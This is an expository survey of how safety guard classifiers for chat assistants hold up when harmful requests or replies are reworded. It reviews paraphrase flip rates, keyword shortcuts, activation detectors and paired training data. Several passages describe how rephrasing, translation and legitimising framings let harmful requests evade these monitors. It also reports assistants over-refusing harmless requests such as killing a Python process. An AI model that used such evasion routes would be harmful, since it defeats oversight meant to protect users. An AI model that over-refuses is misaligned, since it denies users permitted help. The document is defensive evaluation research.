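# Robustness of content-moderation classifiers to rephrased harmful requests

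## What moderation classifiers do and why rewording can change their verdict

A moderation classifier is a model that reads the text passing between a user and a large language model and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies run one alongside a chat assistant because assistants trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply with them. Many papers call these classifiers guard models or guardrails. Earlier moderation tools were fairly small models that screened posts and comments on the web. Since late 2023, most well-known open guard models have been language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to produce a verdict instead of an answer.

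Moderation classifiers can give opposite verdicts on two sentences that serve the same purpose but are worded differently. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that a classifier scored one polite refusal, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that," at 0.98, which is well within the safe range. It scored another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations," at 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both refusals are harmless, but the second contains the word "unsafe".

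### Where the classifier sits

A developer can put the classifier before the assistant, after it, or in both places. A classifier placed before the assistant reads the user's request, and the system blocks the request if the verdict is unsafe. This is quick and saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the verdict has to rest on the request alone. A classifier placed after the assistant reads the reply, usually with the request as context, and the system withholds the reply if the verdict is unsafe. This classifier can check the potentially harmful text itself, but the user has to wait while the assistant finishes writing. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a version of the team's classifier that avoids this delay by scoring each token (a word or piece of a word) as the assistant produces it, so the system can cut a reply off partway. The team reports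 a modest loss of accuracy compared with the version that reads whole texts.

Requests and replies need different tests. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats them as separate tasks, on the grounds that users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. In its example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is not. Under the rules in *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024), a request must neither contain nor seek forbidden content, while a reply must not generate it. When the classifier judges a reply, the request serves only as context.

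The reverse of the tiger case is a harmful request followed by a refusal. The reply is safe, but a classifier that lets the request influence its verdict on the reply will wrongly flag it as harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested for this influence and saw the verdict change in roughly 30% of cases for several classifiers. Models with separate instructions for requests and replies largely avoided the problem.

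Even a correct "safe" label on a reply can't show whether the assistant helped. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless text. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained their classifier to detect refusals as a separate task. Refusal detection matters mostly to researchers, who use these classifiers to grade other models as well as to filter traffic. When a classifier is used for grading, its errors caused by wording affect the safety scores of the models it grades.

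Five families of classifier recur in the research, all with weights that anyone can download:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, now in its fourth generation, takes a written policy as part of its input and answers "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by the categories violated.
- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, judges harm in the request, harm in the reply, and refusal.
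- ShieldGemma, from Google, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text breaks a stated rule; a successor, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), moderates images.
- Granite Guardian, from IBM, also answers "Yes" or "No", and Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, trained it to check as well whether a reply sticks to the documents supplied with the question.
- Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen Team, covers 119 languages and dialects and adds a third label, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ.

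### How a verdict-token classifier learns

The developer starts with a general language model and a collection of examples that people (or other models) have already marked safe or unsafe. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used 13,997 prompts and responses, which Meta's in-house red team, its specialists in provoking bad behaviour from models, had annotated. Each example becomes a form with the policy at the top, the conversation below it, and an instruction to assess the user's or the assistant's message. The correct way to complete the form is a single word, the verdict token. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the right word becomes more probable. For a text *x* with the correct label *y*, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

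L = −log p(*y* | *x*).

When the classifier is in use, the software reads off how likely the model finds each of the two words and turns the pair into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(ℓ_unsafe) / (exp(ℓ_unsafe) + exp(ℓ_safe)),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the word. ShieldGemma's version has two extra constants for tuning; Granite Guardian's adds up variant spellings of "Yes" and "No" among the 20 likeliest tokens. The idea is the same in both.

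The text *x* may run to hundreds of words, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts a one-word label from it. Suppose every harmful training example contains at least one of fifty alarming words and no harmless example does. The model could learn to answer "unsafe" whenever one of those words appears, or it could learn to work out what the person is trying to do. Both rules label every training example correctly and can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so nothing in the training signal favours the second. Lek and colleagues make the general point that any function that separates the two classes on the training data satisfies the training objective. They are promoting a rival method, which trains a model to reconstruct the text itself, but this point follows from the formula whether or not their method is better.

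The keyword list is an example of a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text harmful. Real data are messier than the fifty-word example, but learning a word that predicts the label 95% of the time still removes most of the loss. The model can then learn about intent only from the remaining 5% of examples.

Such correlations are hard to keep out because people who want harmful things often name them. Developers can also introduce these correlations by accident. To cover every topic in their training data, the Qwen Team listed keywords for each category of harm and instructed the model that wrote the examples to include them. To counter this risk, they also generated safe and unsafe examples with similar sentence structures, so that incidental words would not determine the label.

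### One shortcut, two errors

A rule that looks only at the word "kill" must get either "kill a Python process", a routine programming phrase for stopping a program, or "kill a person" wrong. The pair comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 harmless requests in alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing as few words as possible. If the rule blocks both requests, a programmer can't get help, an error called over-blocking. The rule also lets through a request to hurt someone in mild, everyday words, because the request doesn't contain "kill".

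Röttger and colleagues tested chat assistants and found that the worst, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless test requests and partly refused another 21.6%. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Classifiers also overreact to particular words, some much more than others. On a set of harmless requests like "how to kill a mosquito", Lek and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 was correct 95% of the time, WildGuard 77%, and the smallest Granite Guardian 28%.

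When a classifier's scores put texts in the right order, the two errors depend on how strict it is. A stricter classifier blocks too much, and a laxer one lets too much through. A shortcut puts texts in the wrong order, so changing the strictness can't fix both errors. If the mildly worded harmful request scores 0.2 and the Python question scores 0.8, any cut-off low enough to catch the first also blocks the second. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report both errors rising together in a related setting, software agents trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

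### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 invented requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1, the figure that papers quote most, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

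F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

F1 depends on how much harmless text is in the test. If the error rates stay the same but the number of harmless requests rises from 900 to 9,900, which is closer to what a public chatbot might receive, the classifier blocks 495 of them. Precision then drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a better measure for choosing a classifier for a product. Padhi and colleagues report it for Granite Guardian at false-positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

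All of these counts depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which the system treats a text as unsafe. Papers mostly use 0.5. A classifier can have high precision at that setting because it flags few texts. In the comparison by Padhi and colleagues, the largest ShieldGemma had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.30, against 0.78 and 0.74 for their own 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison is a little unfair, because they gave ShieldGemma only its rule on dangerous content but also tested it on other kinds of harm. The same ShieldGemma got 98% of the mosquito-type requests right, but a classifier that seldom flags anything will also seldom over-block.

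Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on its threshold for calling text unsafe. Its "controversial" label lets a user run it in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe. For the largest version, switching from strict to loose raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 (out of 100) on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user queries, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another public benchmark. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 for English requests, but that uses the better mode for each benchmark, and either mode alone averages about 86. A company that installs the classifier has to pick a mode without knowing which benchmark its users' requests will resemble. The mix of training data also affects the boundary between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive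 on borderline cases.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated classifier gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

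ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n the total. Lek and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, so its confidence was off by about 14 percentage points on average.

Good calibration matters to anyone who acts on the scores, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person, but it does not prove that a classifier understands anything. Suppose 90% of the test texts that contain "kill" are harmful. A classifier that gives each of them a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on those texts, even though it is a keyword filter that blocks the Python question.

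### Ordinary rewording, deliberate rephrasing and unfamiliar text

Claims that a classifier is "robust" can refer to three different conditions. The first is ordinary variation in wording, where people who aren't thinking about the classifier express the same thing in different ways. The natural measure is average performance over the wordings they are likely to use. The second is deliberate rephrasing, where someone picks the wording to change the verdict, so the relevant measure is performance on the worst wording that person can find. The third is out-of-distribution input, which is text unlike the training data in topic, style, length or source. It need not involve a paraphrase or an opponent. For example, a hospital's users may type things that the developer never collected.

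A classifier can catch nearly all natural rewordings of a harmful request and still fail against someone who keeps trying. If 1% of natural rewordings slip past it, its average success rate across ordinary users is 99%. But if someone tries 200 rewordings, each with an independent 1% chance of slipping past, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each failure may need far fewer. Pinneri and Louizos argue that a classifier must cope with natural variation before it can withstand targeted attacks. That seems right, but a classifier that copes with natural variation can still be far from withstanding targeted attacks.

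A classifier that succeeds in one of these conditions may fail in another. Rao and colleagues found that the open classifiers available in early 2024 performed decently on plainly worded harmful requests but much worse on disguised ones. Training a classifier for one condition can also leave its performance in another unchanged, or make it worse. Pinneri and Louizos trained Llama Guard 3 for consistency across ordinary paraphrases, and its average rate of label flips, or changes of verdict between a text and its paraphrase, fell by about 45%. They then rewrote replies in styles absent from the training, such as legal prose and pirate talk. Flips became rarer for replies that the classifier had originally scored as unsafe or borderline, but among those it had confidently scored as safe, the share with at least one flip rose from 6.5% to 10%.

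## Measuring whether a classifier depends on wording

An ordinary benchmark can't reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as matching keywords, if the shortcut also gives the right answers on the benchmark. To tell a keyword filter from a classifier that recognises intent, a tester has to vary wording and harm separately. The verdict should stay the same when the tester rewords a text without changing its meaning, and should change from "unsafe" to "safe" when the tester removes the harm but keeps the sentence pattern.

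### Rewording a text and keeping its meaning

Pinneri and Louizos built their test around paraphrase sets, each consisting of one text and several rewordings of it. They started with replies that a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, gave to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. They told the same model to rephrase each reply while preserving its meaning and tone, then used it again as a judge to throw out rewordings whose meaning had changed. The classifier under test gave the original and each surviving rewording a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the dividing line at 0.5. A set counted as flipped if at least one rewording fell on the other side of the line from the original:

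label flip rate = (sets with at least one flip) / (all sets).

A reply that scores 0.52 can cross the line after a trivial change, which is less worrying than a swing from 0.95 to 0.3. Pinneri and Louizos therefore reported the rate separately for originals that the classifier scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or above). These are the results for six classifiers before any retraining:

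| Classifier | Size (parameters) | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% |
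| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% |

After rewording, between 36% and 75% of the replies confidently classified as unsafe got at least one "safe" verdict, while fewer than 1% of those confidently classified as safe flipped to "unsafe".

The unsafe figures probably come from very few replies. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number in each bin, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14, 38.90% is almost exactly 7 out of 18, and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. The rates they report with replies split only at 0.5 also fit small fractions, such as 13 out of 22 for the larger Llama Guard. These counts are guesses, because multiples of the fractions would give the same percentages. The safe bin must be much bigger, at least for the larger Granite Guardian. Its rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,540 replies, since one flip among fewer would round to a higher figure.

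If the smaller Granite Guardian had 14 replies in its unsafe bin, the 95% confidence interval around its 36% runs from about 16% to 61%. The ranking of the six classifiers in that column is therefore unreliable. The conclusion that rewording often overturns an "unsafe" verdict is safer because all six classifiers show it, although they all judged the same small pool of text.

The average flip rates that Pinneri and Louizos report need careful reading for the same reason. The 44.5% average for the larger Llama Guard is the unweighted mean of the three figures in its row, so a bin with perhaps a few dozen replies counts as much as one with well over a thousand. The share of all replies that flipped must be far lower. The 45% improvement from their training, mentioned earlier, is also in this average.

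The bins also depend on how confident each classifier tends to be, which makes them a poor basis for comparing classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides a classifier's log-odds by a constant, which moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it. No verdict changes, so no set starts or stops flipping. Yet when Pinneri and Louizos applied it to the larger ShieldGemma, the flip rate in the ambiguous bin fell from 50% to about 3%, and the three-bin average fell from 29.8% to 1.1%. With the constant they used, 5, a reply needs an original score above 0.996 to stay in the confidently safe bin, so presumably many stable replies moved into the middle bin and lowered its flip rate. Splitting the replies only at 0.5 avoids this. The six classifiers then have flip rates of 59% to 80% for replies they called unsafe and 0.5% to 4.3% for those they called safe.

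The two sides may differ because most of the replies were harmless, and the small unsafe group contained many that a classifier had flagged by mistake because of one word. Rewording would remove the word and correct the verdict. The rewording model, itself a chat assistant, may also have softened hostile replies. A more worrying explanation is that harmful replies escape detection because of their phrasing. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses no human labels. A "safe" verdict that stays the same after rewording doesn't show that the classifier is right either, since it can be wrong about both versions of a harmful reply.

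Pinneri and Louizos also hand-wrote two sets of 15 to 18 rewordings each, one of polite refusals and one of expressions of agreement. Llama Guard 3 scored each sentence as a reply to many different prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, well within the safe range. The average does not show that, on at least one prompt, its score differed by almost 0.99 from that of the standard refusal it was meant to replace.

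### How set size inflates the flip rate

A set counts as flipped after a single flip, so bigger sets flip more often. If each rewording flips independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flip among *n* rewordings is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 5%, the flip rate is 23% with five rewordings, 40% with ten (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% with twenty, although the classifier is equally sensitive to wording in all three cases. Conversely, a flip rate of 50% could mean that each rewording flips 13% of the time, if the sets have five rewordings, or 7%, if they have ten. Pinneri and Louizos state the number of rewordings only for their two handwritten sets, so their 50% for the larger Llama Guard can't be compared with a figure from someone else's sets.

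Failures on real rewordings aren't independent, either. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat assistants on 370 harmful requests in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. If the failures had been independent, between 26% and 58% of the requests, depending on the assistant, would have drawn a harmful answer in at least one wording. The observed range was 12% to 28%, because the same requests tended to fail in several wordings. Three of the four rewordings came from the same translation software, which may have made them more alike than people's own rewordings would be. Still, the gap is wide enough that testers should count both the set-level flip rate and the rate per rewording, rather than use the formula to calculate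 the second from the first.

Filtering adds a further complication, because the judge rejects more rewordings of some texts than of others and leaves sets of unequal size. There is an exact way to put them on the same footing. For a set with *n* rewordings, of which *f* flip, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one flip is

1 − C(*n* − *f*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A set with 2 flips among 18 rewordings counts as one flipped set under the original measure. At a standard size of five it counts as 0.49 of one. Averaging these values gives a flip rate that is comparable across studies that choose the same *k*, provided their texts and methods of rewording are similar.

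### Rewording requests

Pinneri and Louizos reworded replies, so their figures don't measure how a classifier that screens requests to an assistant responds when a user rephrases one. No published study appears to count the requests for which at least one rewording changes a moderation classifier's label, though three studies from 2026 come close.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) also reworded requests, but they tested agent guards instead of content-moderation classifiers. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by sending e-mail or making payments. An agent guard reads the user's request, the steps taken so far and the next proposed action, and decides whether to block that action. The study used 1,220 proposed actions arising from 58 user requests. The researchers reworded the requests and kept everything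 else the guard read identical. They made six English versions of each request: one with typing errors, four in styles such as terse or polite, and one written by a person.

They also included a placebo, a version that changed only the spacing of the original. Some systems give different verdicts on repeated runs of nearly the same input, and a tester can't know in advance which ones will. The placebo measures how often this happens. One of the 19 guards, the open model gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and between 12.4% and 14.9% under the six rewordings. Without the placebo, it would have looked like the guard most sensitive to wording, when almost all of its flips were noise. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, put each original request to two of their assistants five times. Although 98% of one assistant's repeated answers differed in their text, none of the 370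 requests that had drawn a safe answer later drew an unsafe one.

After subtracting the placebo rate, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that English rewording changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model acting as a guard. It changed 3.5% of the verdicts of ShieldAgent, which its developers trained specifically to judge agents. These are rates per verdict, so they don't grow with the number of rewordings. Translating the requests had larger effects.

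This result is encouraging for agent guards, but it doesn't apply to moderation classifiers, because a classifier that screens requests has only the request to judge. In these tests, the harm was in the agent's action, and the guard could usually judge it from the agent's earlier steps. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the request was missing.

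Zhou and colleagues studied requests, but they measured how assistants answered them, not how a classifier labelled them. Of the requests that got no useful harmful content from the assistant in their original wording, between 5% and 13% got a harmful answer in another wording.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested a moderation classifier on reworded requests. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard 3 scored 1.000 on 600 requests from familiar sources and 0.811 on 2,248 reworded ones. They chose rewordings that superficially suggested the wrong label, such as harmful requests placed in a legitimising argument and harmless ones with a violent-sounding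 word added. The drop is therefore better evidence about difficult rewording than about the variation in everyday use. Because it compares two collections of requests, it also doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

### Removing the harm and keeping the pattern

Testing a classifier on paraphrases can fail to reveal that it depends on certain words if all the paraphrases contain those words. If every version of a harmful request begins with "How to", a classifier that has learned to flag "How to" will give the same verdict on all of them. Detecting this requires also testing the classifier on harmless text that begins with "How to".

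In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on detectors that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Such detectors are attractive because the model computes these numbers anyway, so checking them takes almost no extra compute. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using activations from a model's last layer at the last token of each request. For one detector, they used activations from Gemma 3 4B, with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. It classified 99.0% of the held-out requests correctly.

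They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the harmful requests with innocent ones, keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On these cleaned texts, accuracy fell to 24.4%. Across all 24 combinations of model and datasets, it fell to between 8% and 37%.

The cleaned texts were harmless by design, so 24.4% accuracy means that the detector wrongly flagged about three-quarters of them. This is over-blocking, rather than a failure to detect harmful requests. Some of the paper's wording is ambiguous about this, but the results of its next experiment make sense only if "harmless" was the correct answer. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned texts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals, accuracy on AdvBench recovered to 82.7%. With activations from two other models, it recovered to 96% or more.

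Wang and colleagues don't report checking the cleaned texts one by one. They also gave GPT-4o conflicting instructions, to make the words harmless but preserve the original meaning. Some texts may have stayed harmful, and others may have become nonsense. These flaws can hardly explain three-quarters of the verdicts, though, because rephrasing the same content restored most of them.

The most likely explanation is that the detector had learned to recognise which dataset a request came from. A naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words and short phrases, exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the same dataset pairings. Therefore, 99% accuracy from a more elaborate detector is weak evidence that it recognises harm.

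Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the detectors relied on trigger words, using the harmless requests from XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. The detectors flagged 40% to 80% of them. In another experiment, the harmful training requests came from a different collection. The Gemma detector was 99.6% accurate on requests from its own training sources but recognised only 34.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The same kind of detector can thus flag harmless requests that contain familiar patterns and miss harmful ones that don't.

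The results of Mishra and colleagues suggest that a good part of this problem comes from narrow training data rather than from reading activations. They trained several detectors on 2,000 examples per class, including harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful ones that don't, and tested them on the reworded requests. Latent Guard, a published activation-based detector, reached an AUROC of 0.65, well below the 0.75 of a classifier that uses only word frequencies. But a simple linear classifier on the activations reached 0.81, as did Llama Guard 3 and a classifier using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate and much smaller model. Activations can therefore support a reasonable detector, but on this evidence they hold little information about harm that can't be obtained from the text alone.

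Wang and colleagues didn't run verdict-token classifiers on the cleaned texts, so the 24% doesn't measure how well Llama Guard or its rivals perform. They asked three language models directly whether requests were malicious, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. But those requests came from the original datasets, which a word counter also classifies well. Running the cleaned texts through a verdict-token classifier would take little effort and be more informative.

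### Checks before trusting the result

A changed verdict is a fault only if the rewording kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos list a rewording of "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raises Llama Guard 3's score from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people to enter, so a changed verdict is defensible.

They tested their automatic judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They counted a rating of at least 4 out of 5 as equal meaning, and by that standard the judge was right about 64% of the pairs it called equivalent. Its precision passed 90% only when they kept just its most confident answers, which discarded more than 93% of the true matches. The 64% figure probably understates the judge's precision on actual rewordings, because only about a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were equivalent, while most attempted paraphrases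 presumably succeed. If four in five succeeded and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the rewordings it accepted would be sound. But a failed paraphrase is usually close to the original, which makes it harder to detect than an unrelated sentence.

Having people read the rewordings is a better way to check that they preserve intent, and it needn't take much work. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two judge models from different companies, then had a person read 580 of the rewritten requests. Zhou and colleagues recalculated their results using only the rewordings judged to preserve intent. For the assistant with the largest effect, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one wording fell only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%.

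The filter used to select harmless texts can also bias a test. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) built a set of harmless requests and paraphrases, keeping only texts whose combined score from three existing safety classifiers was between 0.30 and 0.70. This suits a study of refusals by chat assistants. But a tester who reused the set on moderation classifiers would start with texts that such classifiers already score as borderline, and would see more flips than with ordinary text.

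Flips also have to be sorted by direction and checked against correct labels, because the same number of flips can make a guard more accurate or less. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger made requests longer and more polite, one small guard's false-positive rate fell by 4.8 percentage points and another's rose by 3.0. When they translated the requests, ShieldAgent changed up to 12% of its verdicts, the worst result in the study if only flips are counted, yet its false-positive rate fell in all five languages and its recall held up. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewordings to harmless requests as a control. Of the harmless requests the assistants had answered, 6% to 18% were refused in some other wording, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed.

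A classifier that gives every text the same label has a flip rate of zero. Something close to this happened when Pinneri and Louizos tried training classifiers towards the average score of each paraphrase set. Flips nearly vanished, but scores drifted upwards until some classifiers rated no reply as confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Even without retraining, a more consistent classifier can be less accurate. The larger ShieldGemma had a lower average flip rate than the larger Llama Guard (29.8% against 44.5%) but labelled only 48% of that benchmark correctly, against 72%.

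Adding the miss rate to the false-positive rate reveals a classifier that always gives the same answer, because its sum is exactly 1. Mishra and colleagues calculated this sum for harmful and harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Latent Guard's sum was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on which model's activations it used, so it did little better on these requests than always giving the same answer. Llama Guard 3's sum was 0.50.

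When both classifiers flagged about 4.5% of the harmless reworded requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the harmful reworded requests and the word-frequency classifier caught 24%.

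## Building training data in which keywords do not decide the label

Before training starts, a developer can break the link between alarming words and the "unsafe" label by adding harmless texts that contain the same words. The developer can also hide those words, so that the classifier has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

Adding harmless texts changes what the training loss rewards. Take a harmful request and a harmless one that share a keyword. A classifier that looks only at the keyword must give both the same probability *p* of being unsafe, so its loss on the two together is

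−log *p* − log(1 − *p*).

This loss is smallest at *p* = 0.5, where it is about 0.69 per text. The keyword rule cannot go lower on the pair, but a classifier that recognises intent can bring its loss close to zero. A harmless text that matches the harmful one in topic and vocabulary but differs in intent is a paired counterfactual.

### Edited film reviews

The idea came from research on ordinary text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. They then trained a small neural network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy depended on which reviews it had learned from:

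| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones. It had probably picked up cues such as a film's genre, which the workers had no reason to change. Training on both sets recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the combined set was also twice as large.

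BERT, a larger language model pretrained on a large amount of general text, lost less accuracy on the edited reviews. Today's moderation classifiers start from even larger models, so they may have less to gain from paired data. But on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy dropped by more than 30 percentage points on edited examples.

In the second task, a classifier that saw only one of the two sentences was still right 69% of the time, though one sentence shouldn't be enough to answer and guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on original and edited examples together, it did no better than guessing. A developer of moderation data could run a similar check by training a classifier that only counts words on the pairs. If it can tell the harmful texts from their harmless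 counterparts, the words alone still predict the label.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues used the same kind of edit for testing, creating contrast sets of test examples with small changes that reverse the correct answer. Researchers now apply paired edits to agent guards too. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) uses 64 agent steps, half safe and half unsafe, all containing a suspected marker. The study fixed the edits before running any guard on them, which prevented picking examples that gave a striking result. It did not have people independently check that the edits did not change the correct labels.

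Small edits can be monotonous and are slow to make by hand, with each edited review taking a worker about five minutes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes, which produced more natural and varied reviews. In some settings, training on these worked better than training on human edits. But larger changes make the two reviews in a pair differ in more ways, and a classifier can learn any consistent difference as a new shortcut.

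### How HaloGuard builds its pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes machine-written pairs on a much larger scale. HaloGuard is an open-weights moderation classifier for requests, available with 0.8 billion or 4 billion parameters. Its developers generate the training data from a written policy, an approach they take from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

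The policy has 46 parts, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary subjects such as programming and cooking. These parts divide into 490 categories, which divide into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a list of vocabulary that harmful requests share with legitimate ones, and a list of the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for harm. For example, arson shares much of its vocabulary with fire investigation, so its list of legitimate uses includes forensic analysis and fire-science education.

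The developers give a language model a subcategory and a real text to imitate in length and tone. The model writes a harmful request and a harmless twin in a single call. For arson, one request is about setting a fire and the other is about investigating one, and they share as much vocabulary as possible. The harmless twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. Its specification lists four to six real statutes, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents and rules out operational detail.

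The narrow subcategories matter here. "Violence" has no obvious harmless twin, but a particular aspect of arson does.

The finished corpus has 1,259,451 records:

| Type of request | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The two harmless groups address different mistakes. Harmless requests close to a harmful topic teach the classifier not to block a fire investigator, and ordinary requests teach it not to block everyday text with odd formatting or an aggressive tone. If alarming words were equally common in the first two groups, a text containing one would be harmful 42% of the time, against 35% for the whole corpus, so the word would carry very little information about the label.

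Not all of this material comes in pairs. The pool from which the developers drew the corpus contains 155,769 harmless twins, so strict one-to-one pairing would require about 311,500 records with a link to a partner, but only 231,231 have one. Either some harmful requests have several twins or some links are missing. The developers' claim of exhaustive one-to-one pairing seems to apply to the policy's subcategories rather than to individual requests.

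They divided the data more carefully than many developers do. A harmful request, its twin, their translations and all their reformatted versions go into the same set, whether training, evaluation or test. If a harmful request were in the training set and its twin in the test set, the classifier could seem to judge intent when it had only seen the topic before.

### New shortcuts

Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones removes a shortcut only if it appears equally in both. The developers discovered this when they translated only the harmful requests in an early version, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. They then translated the harmless counterparts as well, into 46 languages.

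The problem shrank, but the 0.8-billion-parameter model still flags 68.5% of harmless requests in the Indic languages tested and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin coverage, claiming that these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful training texts. Its own figures contradict that. Harmful texts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data but only 26.7% of the data for European and Semitic languages, where the false-positive rate is 16.2%, the lowest of any group. Something else must be responsible, perhaps the quality of the translations or the base model's weaker grasp of some languages.

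The nine legitimate angles may also create a shortcut. If harmless twins regularly mention statutes, agencies or historical events and harmful requests don't, a classifier can learn to treat those mentions as a sign of safety. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the model card for the smaller version, demonstrates the classifier on two questions about the same toxic gas. One states an intention to hurt people, and the other opens with "For a history class". The classifier labels both correctly, but a rule that looked only for the stated intention and the history-class opening would do the same.

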